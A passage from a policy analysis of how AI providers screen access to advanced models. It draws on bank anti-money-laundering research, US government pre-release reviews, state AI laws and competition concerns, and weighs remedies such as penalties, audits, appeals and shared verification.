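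This applies to AI access by analogy, with a hosted model as the superior service and an open-weight model as the basic one. But several companies sell leading AI models, and few people decide whether to become thieves based on a model's price. Obidzinski and Verdier also count lawbreakers' own benefits in welfare, while the formula in the earlier sections excludes them.

Their condition for lawbreakers is still useful. If an AI provider only refuses attackers, φ is zero, and the right side of the condition is also zero at any detection rate below 100%. A better screen then stops more of the attackers who apply but doesn't discourage any from applying. Only the cost of a disguise, or some consequence beyond refusal, can discourage them.

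### What banks did under heavy penalties

Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, analyses what happens when banks are fined for laundering they fail to report but not for reporting innocent customers. Suppose a report costs $50, an ordinary-looking transfer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being laundering, and investigators discover 5% of unreported laundering. Once the fine exceeds $1 million, it is cheaper for the bank to report even ordinary-looking transfers. If it reports everything, the reports no longer show investigators where to look. In the model, raising fines therefore increases prosecutions at first but eventually reduces them.

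In a 2006 version of the paper, Takáts found a similar pattern in the United States. Estimates of the amount laundered were stable, but banks' reports kept increasing through 2004 while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. These national totals are weak evidence about fines because the September 2001 attacks changed much else in law enforcement during that period.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found a better result in Italy, using data on individual banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Supervision can therefore improve reporting without filling it with false alarms.

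An AI provider that had to report everyone it refused could easily produce too many reports. At the 1% setting in the worked example, it would report 1,084 people, of whom 85 (8%) were malicious. If heavy fines pushed it to the 20% setting, it would report 20,074 people, of whom 94 (0.5%) were malicious, so the police would have to investigate almost 19,000 more honest people to reach 9 more malicious ones.

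Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks also pay for false alarms. Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, and that already gives banks a stronger reason to report.

Banks can also avoid risk by refusing whole groups of customers. *Fixing AML* (Woodsome and Ramachandran, 2018) describes large international banks that withdrew from certain countries and types of business, partly because of the cost of complying with rules on illicit finance. The number of active relationships through which banks make international payments for one another fell by 6% between 2011 and the end of 2016. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of money transfer companies had lost access to traditional financial services, and a quarter of those found no workaround.

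Small countries lost access partly because they generated too few payments to cover the cost of checking them. AI providers could make the same calculation about independent testers or small foreign firms. If a proper review costs $200 and the applicant will bring in $15, a provider that faces heavy penalties will do better to refuse the whole group. Woodsome and Ramachandran add that exclusion pushes legitimate payments into unregulated channels, where crime is harder to detect. Excluded AI users could similarly switch to open-weight models, which nobody monitors.

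### The US government as gatekeeper

In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could use new models. An executive order in early June set up a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to O'Brien. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticises the order for using a classified threshold to decide which models it covers.

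On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the government's request. Accounts differ on how much control officials had. O'Brien writes that the administration approved the customers, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved them one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials who they were. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began a general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

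OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

A government has more reason than a company to care about an attack's victims, and its intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front. But a government loses no revenue when it refuses someone, and the public is more likely to blame officials for an attack than for a delay. Government control could therefore turn a screen that is too lax into one that is too strict. If GPT‑5.6 Sol was worth $500 a year more than its predecessor to each of a million users, the 13-day delay cost them about $18 million in total and was worthwhile only if the extra testing prevented more harm than that.

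The government's joint reviews with Anthropic are easier to defend because they cover only the company's highest access tier, where one mistaken approval could do enormous harm. But a refused applicant needs to know whether the company or the government objected, so that it knows whose concerns to address.

### Legal duties to verify users

The June executive order covers model releases and does not require developers to check their customers' identities. The new state laws on advanced AI also deal mainly with developers' conduct. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York opened a registration portal in November for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration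 Portal* (2026). These developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

Such laws could still make screens stricter, because a developer may have to report a serious incident caused by an attacker it gave access to, but it doesn't have to report refusing an honest tester.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, as RUSI explains. These powers apply to models and their developers, and the office can use them without a check on every customer.

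China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, directly require providers of services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities before letting them publish content. Providers can do this with a phone number or identity card, for example.

Governments can also require verification indirectly. A company ordered to exclude foreign nationals, as Anthropic was in June, has to find out which of its users are foreign.

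### Protecting the public or the firm's market position

Some critics argue that safety rules protect the companies that propose them. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, makes this case against Anthropic's proposed rules for large AI developers. The rules would require these developers to undergo outside evaluations and report regularly, and courts could pause their future releases. Anthropic already employs people to do much of this work, so a legal requirement would add less to its costs than to a challenger's. Customers would lose if the rules delayed cheaper models or kept them off the market. For example, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for Fable 5.

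Provos writes about releasing models, but a legal duty to screen users would raise the same concern. If a vetting programme cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on vetting, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. A developer of open-weight models couldn't comply.

Gatekeeping can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic sells a service that scans code for flaws, and it decides which security firms can use its least restricted models. Some of those firms may compete with its service. RUSI adds that AI companies can gain an advantage in winning government contracts by giving the government early access to their models.

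In the companies' defence, screening costs them sales. Anthropic says its public models block most security work to limit what attackers can do, and that it is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. It also gives free credits to open-source projects and lets the public use its models to find vulnerabilities, which a company that wanted to keep security work for itself would be unlikely to do.

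Provos accepts that the best argument for intervention is that a model could enable someone with modest resources to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that punishing them afterwards would be too late. But controlling access prevents this only if attackers can't easily get the ability elsewhere, and Provos thinks that in computer security they already can. On biology, Provos cites a trial in which 5.2% of novices with access to leading models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, and Provos acknowledges that newer ones might do better. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists.

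A company can want both to prevent attacks and to protect its market position. An auditor could therefore learn more by comparing approval rates for similar applicants that do and don't compete with the company than by debating its sincerity. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts but mostly advises refused applicants to try again, so it does better on criteria than on recourse.

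### Comparing the remedies

Penalties for both kinds of error could bring the provider's choice closer to society's. Suppose the provider pays r for each attacker it admits and t for each honest applicant it refuses. It then admits an applicant when q is below (m + t)/(r + t). In the worked example, a penalty of $26,000 per admitted attacker would by itself make the provider too strict, but adding $50 per wrongful refusal would correct the threshold. Together, the two penalties also give the provider almost four times as much incentive to improve detection as the 3.5% share did.

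Regulators can't raise both penalties without limit, because at about $57,000 per attacker and $128 per wrongful refusal, the penalties would use up the provider's whole profit. The same problem arose in Obidzinski and Verdier's example. A subsidy for better screening would avoid it. Obidzinski and Verdier's model assumes that the regulator discovers every mistake, but a real regulator rarely knows whether a refused applicant was honest.

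Test applications can supply some of that information. An auditor could recruit 200 genuine security firms to apply and count the refusals. If the provider refused 10, its false rejection rate for such firms would probably be between 2% and 8%. The auditor could also invent front companies to estimate the detection rate, but only for the disguises it thought of. Publishing both rates, without revealing which disguises worked, would let customers and regulators compare providers. Testing and publishing would cost far less than a badly set penalty, so they are the best remedy to try first.

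Appeals to an outside reviewer would help users whose cases the provider has no financial reason to reconsider. Charging the provider for each appeal it loses would also slightly penalize wrongful refusals. But outside reviewers don't bear the harm if they clear an attacker, so auditors should test their decisions too. If a refusal rests on classified intelligence, the reviewer would need permission to see it.

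Shared verification would reduce costs for everyone, especially small providers. Woodsome and Ramachandran describe central services that collect and verify information about banks' customers, so that each bank does not have to repeat the work. In one arrangement, customers supply their information for free and banks pay to see it. A security firm could similarly prove its record once and apply to several AI companies.

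If providers share a single screening decision, they all make the same mistake when it is wrong. Suppose each of five providers misses 10% of attackers. If they decide independently, an attacker who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting into at least one. A shared decision would lower that chance to 10%, but an attacker who passed would get into all five. If each provider has a 5% chance of refusing an honest user, five independent decisions would almost never shut that user out everywhere, but a shared decision would do so 5% of the time. It is safer for providers to share verified facts, such as a company's age and owners, and make their own decisions.

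Someone must also be responsible when the shared information is wrong. Woodsome and Ramachandran urged regulators to clarify who was liable and how far banks could rely on these services. If an AI provider had to pay for harm done by an attacker whom a shared service had wrongly verified, it would probably repeat the checks itself, and much of the saving from sharing them would disappear.
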